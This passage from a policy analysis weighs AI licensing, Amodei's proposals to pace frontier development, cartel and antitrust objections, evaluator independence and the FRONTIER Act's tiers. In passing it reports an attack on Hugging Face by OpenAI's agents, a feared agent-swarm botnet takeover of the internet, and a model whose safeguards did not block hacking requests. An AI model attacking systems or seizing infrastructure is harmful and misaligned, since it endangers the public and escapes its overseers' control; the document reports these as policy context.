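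### Whether a licence can stop spread across borders

That reply is persuasive only if a licence would slow the spread, but many of the likely new holders are abroad. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are all made by Chinese companies, which do not need American permission to publish a model. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking. An American who wanted such help could download the model, although using it for a crime would still be illegal.

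An American licence could slow foreign developers indirectly by requiring companies to protect their weights from theft and to stop competitors from training on their models' answers. It might also delay the release of new models that foreign developers would otherwise study. AISI's lag of four to seven months arose without a licence, when American companies already had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, so it does not measure the time a licence would add.

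Even a delay of a few months could be valuable when an ability is new. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But such a delay helps only once for each ability. If progress plateaued and foreign developers caught up with the best American models, an American licence would then mainly restrict American firms.

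Stopping the spread of dangerous AI for years would require international controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states cooperate to keep it from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they do with nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would track advanced chips, protect research and model weights from theft, and require safeguards in the models. A national licence could support such an agreement but could not replace it.

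The largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore go too far in saying that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which is why they think the nuclear comparison fails. But this constraint weakens as each run needs fewer chips. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. The paper calls this too deterministic, because the outcome also depends on many people's decisions about security and safeguards, but agrees that the ways AI spreads are becoming harder for regulators to see and police.

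International control would therefore be easiest before a plateau or early in one, while few countries and companies could build frontier models. It would get harder each year as methods became cheaper, though more slowly if algorithms stopped improving entirely. The argument that a plateau spreads danger is a much stronger reason to act early than to keep a national licence indefinitely.

### An invented comparison of costs and benefits

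A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, and a licence halves the chance that each developer with a dangerous model causes one. The licence costs society $3 billion a year in lost competition, delay and administration. Its yearly benefit is

number of developers × yearly risk from each × ½ × $1 trillion

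| Developers with a dangerous model | Yearly risk from each | Harm avoided per year | Result after the $3 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | $2 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| 20 | 0.1% | $10 billion | Gain of $7 billion |
| 20 | 0.01% | $1 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

With four developers, the licence costs $1 billion a year more than it saves. If progress continued and doubled the risk from each developer within a year, the licence would save $4 billion and become worthwhile. If progress plateaued and there were still four developers, the annual loss would continue, which is the case critics have in mind.

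If the plateau lets sixteen more developers reach the same level, the licence becomes clearly worthwhile, even though no model has improved. But if society uses the time to strengthen its defences and cuts the risk from each developer to a tenth, the licence is again not worthwhile, even with twenty developers.

The table assumes that the licence costs $3 billion however many firms could enter, but the cost probably rises with that number, because a law that deters sixteen capable competitors does more economic harm than one that deters none. Suppose the $3 billion covers the first four developers and each further one adds $250 million. With twenty developers, the licence then costs $7 billion and still has a net benefit of $3 billion a year. If each further developer adds $500 million instead, the licence costs $11 billion and has a net loss of $1 billion a year.

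If the competition suppressed were worth $500 million a year for each new developer, the licence would lose $1 billion a year with any number of developers above four. Halving a 0.1% risk of $1 trillion in harm is also worth $500 million, so each new developer would add equally to the licence's costs and benefits. The spread of dangerous models strengthens the case for a licence only if the harm the licence prevents from each new developer is worth more than the competition it suppresses.

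Foreign developers reduce the benefit further. If fifteen of the twenty are abroad and ignore the licence, it affects only five and saves $2.5 billion a year, less than the original $3 billion cost. It would have to cover at least six developers to break even, before counting any extra cost of exclusion. The calculation also leaves out open weights. Once a developer had published a dangerous model, the calculation would have to include everyone who might misuse it, and licensing developers would do little about most of them.

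In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. That is a serious problem here, because a tenfold change in one risk reverses the result in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. They also think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject.

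The same uncertainty is a problem for critics of licensing. Anyone who says that licensing is no longer worth its burdens once progress plateaus is assuming that the remaining danger is small, that few new developers add to it, or that a licence cannot reach those who do. The example shows that the speed of progress alone cannot decide whether licensing is justified, though it does not tell us whether any of these assumptions is true. A legislature would also need to know who had the dangerous models, how good the defences were and how many developers the law could reach.

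### If progress starts again

A legislature that found its licence too burdensome during a plateau might still hesitate to abolish it, because progress could resume. Some White House advisers took the launch of GPT-5 as evidence against fears of rapid progress, but less than a year later, after Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei called for binding rules. A government that had dismissed its testers in the meantime would have had to rebuild its team when it most needed one.

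People who expect very powerful AI would give this possibility great weight. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts a profound jump in capabilities and says the cause of that jump is two to ten years away. It also disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Someone who shared the group's forecast would treat a year or two of little progress as a pause, while someone who thought AI was an ordinary technology would be readier to treat the slowdown as lasting.

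Institutions can take a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan note that controlling nuclear weapons required an international agency, a treaty and decades of diplomacy. They use this to show how burdensome such controls are, but it is also a reason to start before an emergency. Pilz and colleagues recommend setting up precautionary mechanisms in advance, because it is hard to predict which abilities will favour attackers or prove impossible to control.

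A government can prepare for a restart without enforcing a licence throughout the plateau. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it needs three years to build a licensing system from scratch but only one year to revive a dormant one. If progress resumed and made a licence worth $7 billion a year after costs, as in the second row of the table, having a dormant system would bring the licence into force two years sooner, a gain of $14 billion. With a 10% chance of a restart each year, that readiness would be worth $1.4 billion a year. This would easily justify spending $200 million a year on a testing office, but not $3 billion a year on a working licence that had little other benefit.

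If the licensing system lay dormant, skilled testers might leave an office that had no power and little to examine, and tests designed for old models might miss the abilities of new ones. To prevent this, the office would need regular access to the latest models, including unreleased ones, and real work to do. It could, for example, study how criminals used existing models and help hospitals or software companies repair the weaknesses it found, which would be useful even if progress never resumed.

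If a government keeps a licensing power in reserve, officials might use it without good reason. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that demands for emergency control over AI could keep growing, and they recall that the American government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI develops differently than expected. They and the supporters of licensing could therefore agree on keeping testers and access to new models during a plateau, while still disagreeing about whether a company should need permission to release a model.

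## Slowing the frontier by law, and the charge that it creates a cartel

A law could slow AI progress even while the technology still had plenty of room to improve. When progress slows because the technology has plateaued, the leading companies run out of ways to pull ahead and the others catch up. When a law slows it, whether the others catch up depends on which companies the law holds back. A law that held them all back equally could preserve the ranking that existed when it took effect.

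The argument that slower progress weakens the case for licensing does not apply when a law causes the slowdown. Only the law would be stopping developers from building more dangerous models, so repealing it because progress had slowed would remove the cause of the slowdown.

### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

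Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, as some banks do with their supervisors, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, without stopping training, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

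Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control dangers. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Hot Air, the government could block training, internal use or release if it followed a defined administrative process. That power takes the plan beyond Amodei's June proposal and close to requiring developers to hold a licence.

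The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory and limit the speed of self-improvement. A company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The last principle is that the law should control the pace of frontier development more generally.

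Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety research. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

OpenAI responded within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit needs a way to measure progress. *AI #197*, a round-up on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. Perplexity would be an incomplete measure for a regulator,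 because post-training and better tools can make a model more dangerous without changing the base model.

### Whether the leaders could slow down alone

David Sacks objected in September that leaders who worry about the pace can slow down without a law. He also warned that relief from antitrust law would let them form a cartel, and that the fixed costs of regulation would favor large laboratories.

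Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, but not that the frontier slows as a result. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that every week of restraint gives rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. No company therefore wants to go first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

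Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. The company also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes both of Anthropic's statements, doubts that the latest delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it begins. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The prospectus is better evidence that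 the delay was real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

The reply to Sacks is therefore persuasive about the frontier as a whole, though it does not prove that Anthropic has sacrificed much. If one company holds back, that mostly changes which company leads. The frontier would slow only if the leading companies acted together, which raises the antitrust problem, or if a government required them to slow down.

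### Antitrust and the word "cartel"

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they produce or keep prices high, and American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models more slowly could well be illegal, even if its purpose were good. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

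Congress could give that support by exempting the companies from antitrust law and letting them settle the pace among themselves. Sacks's warning is strongest against this option, because executives who may lawfully discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. They would also have no duty to consider the firms they had not invited.

If Congress set the pace itself, each company could obey the law without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Amodei prefers this route. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. But he expects legislation to take time, and he wants companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps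 to pace AI development*. Until a law passes, the companies' legal protection and the public's protection from the companies would both be at their weakest. Joint standards for security or testing would probably cause little trouble, but an agreed limit on how good the next model may be would be much harder to defend.

A statute can also restrict competition as thoroughly as a private cartel. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new national airlines out for forty years under a law that the existing airlines had wanted. Freedom Bunker reports a related criticism of the second essay from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil. He says that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off, and he expects incumbents to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

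Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic to regulation. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps companies in their current positions. Whether the proposed wait would have that effect depends on who has to observe it.

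### Who gains from a 60- to 90-day wait

Suppose one company leads another by four months, or about 120 days, and both would otherwise improve at the same speed. Suppose also that each wait delays the company's next model by its full length. These figures show how the lead would change:

| Who has to wait | Lead after one more generation | Lead after two |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 days | 120 days |
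| Only the leader | 30 to 60 days | None, or the former leader is up to 60 days behind |
| Both companies | 120 days | 120 days |

A leader that waited alone would lose its position within two generations, so Anthropic can hardly adopt the longer wait without a law. A law that made both companies wait would protect a cautious leader from being overtaken, but its lead would stay at four months rather than grow.

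The table probably exaggerates the delay, because researchers could keep working during the wait with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve itself. They found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37. Those totals depend on a speculative forecast, but if they are roughly right, a leader that was alone in observing the 60-day rule would still lose about four months, which is its entire lead in the example.

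A speed limit can also shrink the leader's advantage in capability, even if its lead in time stays the same. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lead equals about 4.7 points. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates it recently did inside Anthropic, the same four months would equal about 8.9 points. A limit that brought progress back to 14 points a year would leave the companies in the same order but nearly halve the capability gap between them. If self-improvement would otherwise let the leader pull away, followers might be better off with the limit.

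The wording could help followers even more. Anthropic's pledge, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, a law with that trigger would never delay a company whose model only caught up with the best one. Only the leader would wait, and the second row of the table would apply. A cartel of leaders would have little reason to want such a law. The charge would fit much better if the law made every large developer wait, including those far behind.

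OpenAI's idea of setting the same limit for every company on how intelligent a system may become would instead increase competition, provided that the regulator let new firms approach the limit. The leaders would reach it first and the others would catch up, as they would if progress plateaued naturally. More companies would then have models just below the level the government considered too dangerous, and each would know that going further was possible.

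Another approach could hurt entrants badly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to devote set shares of their computing power to outside customers and to safety research, leaving the rest for improving capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough customers to meet a high minimum for the customer share. An entrant still building its first model would have none, so it might have to leave chips idle. The rule could lower prices by making the leaders sell more, but it could also keep out the firms most likely to challenge them later.

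IFP, a think tank, would apply pacing only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for serious risk. A company would then have incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky research to other work, such as developing new applications. Pacing would mostly affect the leaders, since a firm far behind would be unlikely to cross the threshold first.

### Developers outside the law

An American waiting period would not bind developers in China, including those that publish their models' weights, so an American leader would be in the same position against them as a company that waits alone. Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the 60-day rule set them back 126 days, as in Gould and Bostock's estimate, between two and eight months of that lead would remain. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation of models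 by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations.

Amodei's answer is to hold China back by other means. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have time to go slowly, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He supports export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. These policies may be justified on security grounds, and they would make the slowdown safer. They would also restrain the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's, so combining them with the waiting period would protect American incumbents more than the waiting period alone.

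Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in an agreement to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Without an agreement, how long the United States could wait would depend on how much of its lead Congress was prepared to lose.

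Some safety advocates think the proposed wait is far too short to be worth arguing over. Häggström calls the 14-day pledge lame. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the second essay he thought 85 would have been fairer than 50. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is much less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. A short wait would do little harm to competition but add little safety. A wait long enough to satisfy these critics would give up far more of the lead over China unless China slowed too.

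### Small companies and Anthropic's draft bill

Sacks's reply to the second essay concerned a bill that he said Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting in Congress. *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, quotes his reply. Sacks said the bill would apply to models trained with 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what the article says Claude and Gemini now use. In his view, this would cover as many small companies as possible. A start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" have every duty that Anthropic had.

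It is fair to criticize the low threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, it would cover about three times as many models as a threshold of 10^26. If a law is meant to stop AI from building its own successors, there is little reason for it to cover a model trained with a hundredth of the computation used for frontier models, unless post-training has made that model unusually capable.

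Sacks's point about start-ups is weaker. If the draft still has the revenue and spending tests that Baker Botts described, it exempts nearly every start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model. The firms with reason to worry are the few that exceed those limits but haven't caught up with the leaders. They would face the same fixed costs as Anthropic with much less revenue to pay them.

The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's second essay. He writes that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection from regulation would normally want the opposite on both points. But Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing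 nothing (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The draft leaked before the essay was published, so Anthropic may have changed its position. Until it publishes a new text, the draft is better evidence than the essay of what the company would accept in a law.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

The plan gives evaluators a great deal of power, since their reports would show whether a company was keeping to the required pace. Amodei named METR as an example, and critics replied that METR has ties to Anthropic.

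Critics describe two kinds of tie between the evaluator METR and Anthropic. The American Conservative says that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. A widely shared X post by Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that METR's funders depend on that money. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

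That conclusion goes further than his evidence. A grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares is not a payment from Anthropic, and Anthropic could not cancel it. The American Conservative also reports METR's stated position that it takes no money from AI companies, which is compatible with the claim about Open Philanthropy. METR's statement addresses the accusation about the payroll but not the concern that its donors would lose money if Anthropic failed. How serious that concern is depends on how much of METR's budget those donors provide. "In part" could mean a tenth or most of it, and an organisation with other donors could survive the loss of a tenth.

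Even a large financial tie would show only that METR had a motive to favour Anthropic. To show bias, a critic would need to find that METR had softened a finding for Anthropic or exaggerated one for a rival. METR's published work shows no obvious pattern of either. It investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI also published a report on the incident and admitted what had happened. METR has also questioned the methodology of risk reports, a dispute Mowshowitz covers in his October post about Anthropic.

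Bass's theory is hard to test against METR's findings, because a mild report on Anthropic would look like a favour, and he thinks alarming results also help the company by increasing the demand for regulation. METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed could be an honest warning or support for Amodei's campaign, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A better test would be whether a body with different funders, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, reached the same result from the same evidence.

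Anthropic's control over access, which let it redact key evidence from METR's October assessment, is a better-documented problem than METR's funding. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for access may also hesitate to offend that company, whoever funds the evaluator. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, so in this respect Amodei's proposed law would make evaluators more independent than Anthropic's voluntary scheme does.

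Anthropic does pay another evaluator. The American Conservative reports that it has hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years. This is a much more direct financial tie than any the critics allege between Anthropic and METR, because Accenture would lose the money if Anthropic ended the contract. The payment doesn't prove bias, since companies in other industries also pay their own auditors, but it gives Accenture a clear reason to keep Anthropic happy.

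Rivals who fear that an assessor with ties to Anthropic could learn their secrets would also have more to lose under employee-like access, because embedded evaluators would see their training methods and plans long before a release.

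## Ways to regulate frontier developers without shielding them

A government can try to control dangerous models without protecting the companies that already make them. It could exempt smaller firms, help them meet the rules, set time limits for officials, or let the rules expire. Or it could rely on lawsuits instead of licences.

### Rules for large firms only

Exempting small firms spares them the fixed costs of compliance. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to a developer because of its size, whatever models it builds. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect a high spending threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

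A spending test also works when computation no longer predicts capability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the model almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered the company whatever the size of its model.

Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from a particular model. A company might let a foreign spy steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where one bad decision can make a safe product risky overnight. They suggest that developers could report any dangerous abilities they have found, both at regular intervals and before major decisions. Developers would not have to wait for approval,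 so entrants would avoid most of the delay and much of the cost of licensing.

A large company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

They have more trouble answering the objection that a small firm could build a dangerous model. They write that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate systems behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread widely. A second set of rules might work if only a few firms had such systems. Otherwise they favour heavy investment in defences, because limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

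A plateau would widen this gap, because firms far below the $1 billion line could then build models as good as the best. The exemption would let them compete, but it would also leave a larger number of dangerous models outside the law.

Legislators could remove the exemption from any firm whose model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities. If a government body tested some exempt firms' models, a company would gain less by avoiding its own tests, though officials would still have to choose the right firms to test.

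### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. Further duties depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

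| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
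| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months |

None of these duties amounts to a licence. A large developer must register to operate, but the bill doesn't let the department refuse a company that files its details and pays the fee.

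The figures are three-year totals, so the top tier begins at an average of about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in that tier. An entrant that spent $1 billion a year would reach the middle tier's spending threshold after one year but would never reach the top tier's. Once it had also earned $50 million, it would need a yearly audit, while companies in the top tier would also have to pay for continuing assessment.

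Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. That describes the top tier well, but the bottom tier covers every company above the compute threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will cross that threshold by 2028. Still, publishing a report costs little compared with a training run of that size.

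An earlier draft assigned duties by revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the change that brought such laboratories into the bottom tier. But the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that sold almost nothing could spend $20 billion without needing an audit. This gap is serious because the laboratory could still use a dangerous model internally.

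The bill combines the figures of affiliated companies to prevent the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. But its definition of an affiliate, read literally, mentions only control through an intermediary, so a company might argue that a subsidiary it owns directly does not count.

The bill deals with part of the small-firm problem through emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, whatever the company earned, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending one that the model would contribute, in one of several ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

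Even this power does not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them, even if better algorithms brought more dangerous models below them. This protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the rules, but it reduces safety somewhat.

### Whether assessors would become the new bottleneck

The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors rather than the developers. To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The independence rule addresses the concern about assessors with ties to a leading developer. It also reduces the number of candidates, since most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

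Under the bill, very large developers need not hire a verification organisation until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. This prevents the duty from beginning when there are no assessors, but a single organisation with room for one client would start the one-year period for all five companies. Any company that could not find an assessor in that time would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day.

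A shortage would not directly delay their models, because the assessors report on a company's safety and do not approve its releases. The greater risk for competition is in the middle tier, where companies need yearly audits. The auditors need experience in frontier-model safety and would come from much the same pool as the assessors. The five largest companies could put most of that pool under permanent contract, leaving a challenger to pay more or miss its deadline. The bill does not postpone the audit if no auditor is available, and a late challenger would face the same maximum daily fine as the largest companies. Congress could fix this by suspending the audit duty, as well as the assessment duty, until there are enough qualified organisations for every company that needs one.

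Other provisions would help the supply of verification organisations grow. These organisations could subcontract specialised work, and victims of a catastrophe could sue them only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That immunity would make the business less risky to enter but weaken the incentive to be careful. The main safeguard against carelessness is that an organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

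The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verification organisations, and on any barriers to entry. The reports would reveal any shortage of licensed assessors, but Congress would still have to act on the findings. The bill doesn't require the same review of the middle tier's auditors.

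### The bill after the November elections

The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

Trahan is already rewriting it. Citing *Politico*, Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

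Trahan's largest change would let stricter state laws stand. The July bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. That ban has no end date, although Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a three-year limit in the June draft.

This matters to small firms because the July ban protects every company that builds an AI model, including those with no duties under the federal bill. The redraft would let states regulate those companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He represents companies that want a single national rule, but his point follows from fixed costs, which take up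 a larger share of a small firm's budget. The redraft would therefore allow heavier burdens on entrants, but it would also give states a chance to close one of the bill's gaps by covering dangerous models below the federal threshold.

Its prospects are unclear. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

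### Subsidies and official help

If a rule has to cover entrants, the government can help them comply, for example with the subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. If Stigler was right that subsidies attract new firms, the subsidies should also help competition. If compliance cost $10 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, fully subsidizing ten entrants would cost $100 million a year.

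A subsidy would not shorten a long wait or prevent a regulator from refusing a licence. Officials would also have to choose who received it, and they might favour politically connected firms. The FRONTIER Act would charge large and very large developers fees to cover the cost of registration, and it contains no subsidy for developers. It does not specify whether smaller companies should pay less. The fees should be low, since registration involves little more than keeping a list.

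To reduce uncertainty for applicants, *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator and the developer together write down the requirements a model must meet, and the experiments that will test each one, while the model is still in training. An entrant could show this list to investors and prepare the experiments before training ends. It also calls for research into reducing the burden of regulation, and for strict security at the regulator so that competitors can't learn one another's secrets.

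Experienced companies would probably still negotiate better requirements than newcomers. Publishing each negotiated list of requirements, with the secrets removed, would let the next applicant learn from it. But the proposal also requires the regulator's permission before training begins, and newcomers would have to get past that barrier before they got this help.

### Deadlines and appeals

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act include deadlines to limit delay and appeals to limit official discretion. The Commerce Secretary would usually have to warn a developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

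A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state what would end it, so the developer would know what to fix.

These limits would still leave an entrant more exposed than an incumbent. Until a provisional order became final, a developer could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. The entrant imagined earlier, which spent $20 million a month and had nothing else to sell, would spend $30 million during a 45-day order, or $90 million if a final order followed and ran its full term. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by allowing an early appeal to a judge or by compensating companies that won their hearings. Anthropic's draft bill goes further by requiring a judge's decision before the government can stop a model, but that would delay the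 response to a real emergency.

Deadlines on ordinary approvals can also backfire. An understaffed regulator can most easily finish reviewing an application from a company whose methods it already knows, and it may refuse an unfamiliar design because time is running out. The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model once the deadline has passed. This would protect entrants from slow officials, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

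### Expiry dates tied to measured progress

An expiry clause would address the critics' worry that a licence will remain in force after the reason for it has gone. The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on emergency orders but not on the duties it imposes. Its closest equivalent to an expiry clause is the review every two years, which could raise the thresholds if officials found that the thresholds covered companies posing no catastrophic risk. Officials could not lower them again if progress resumed.

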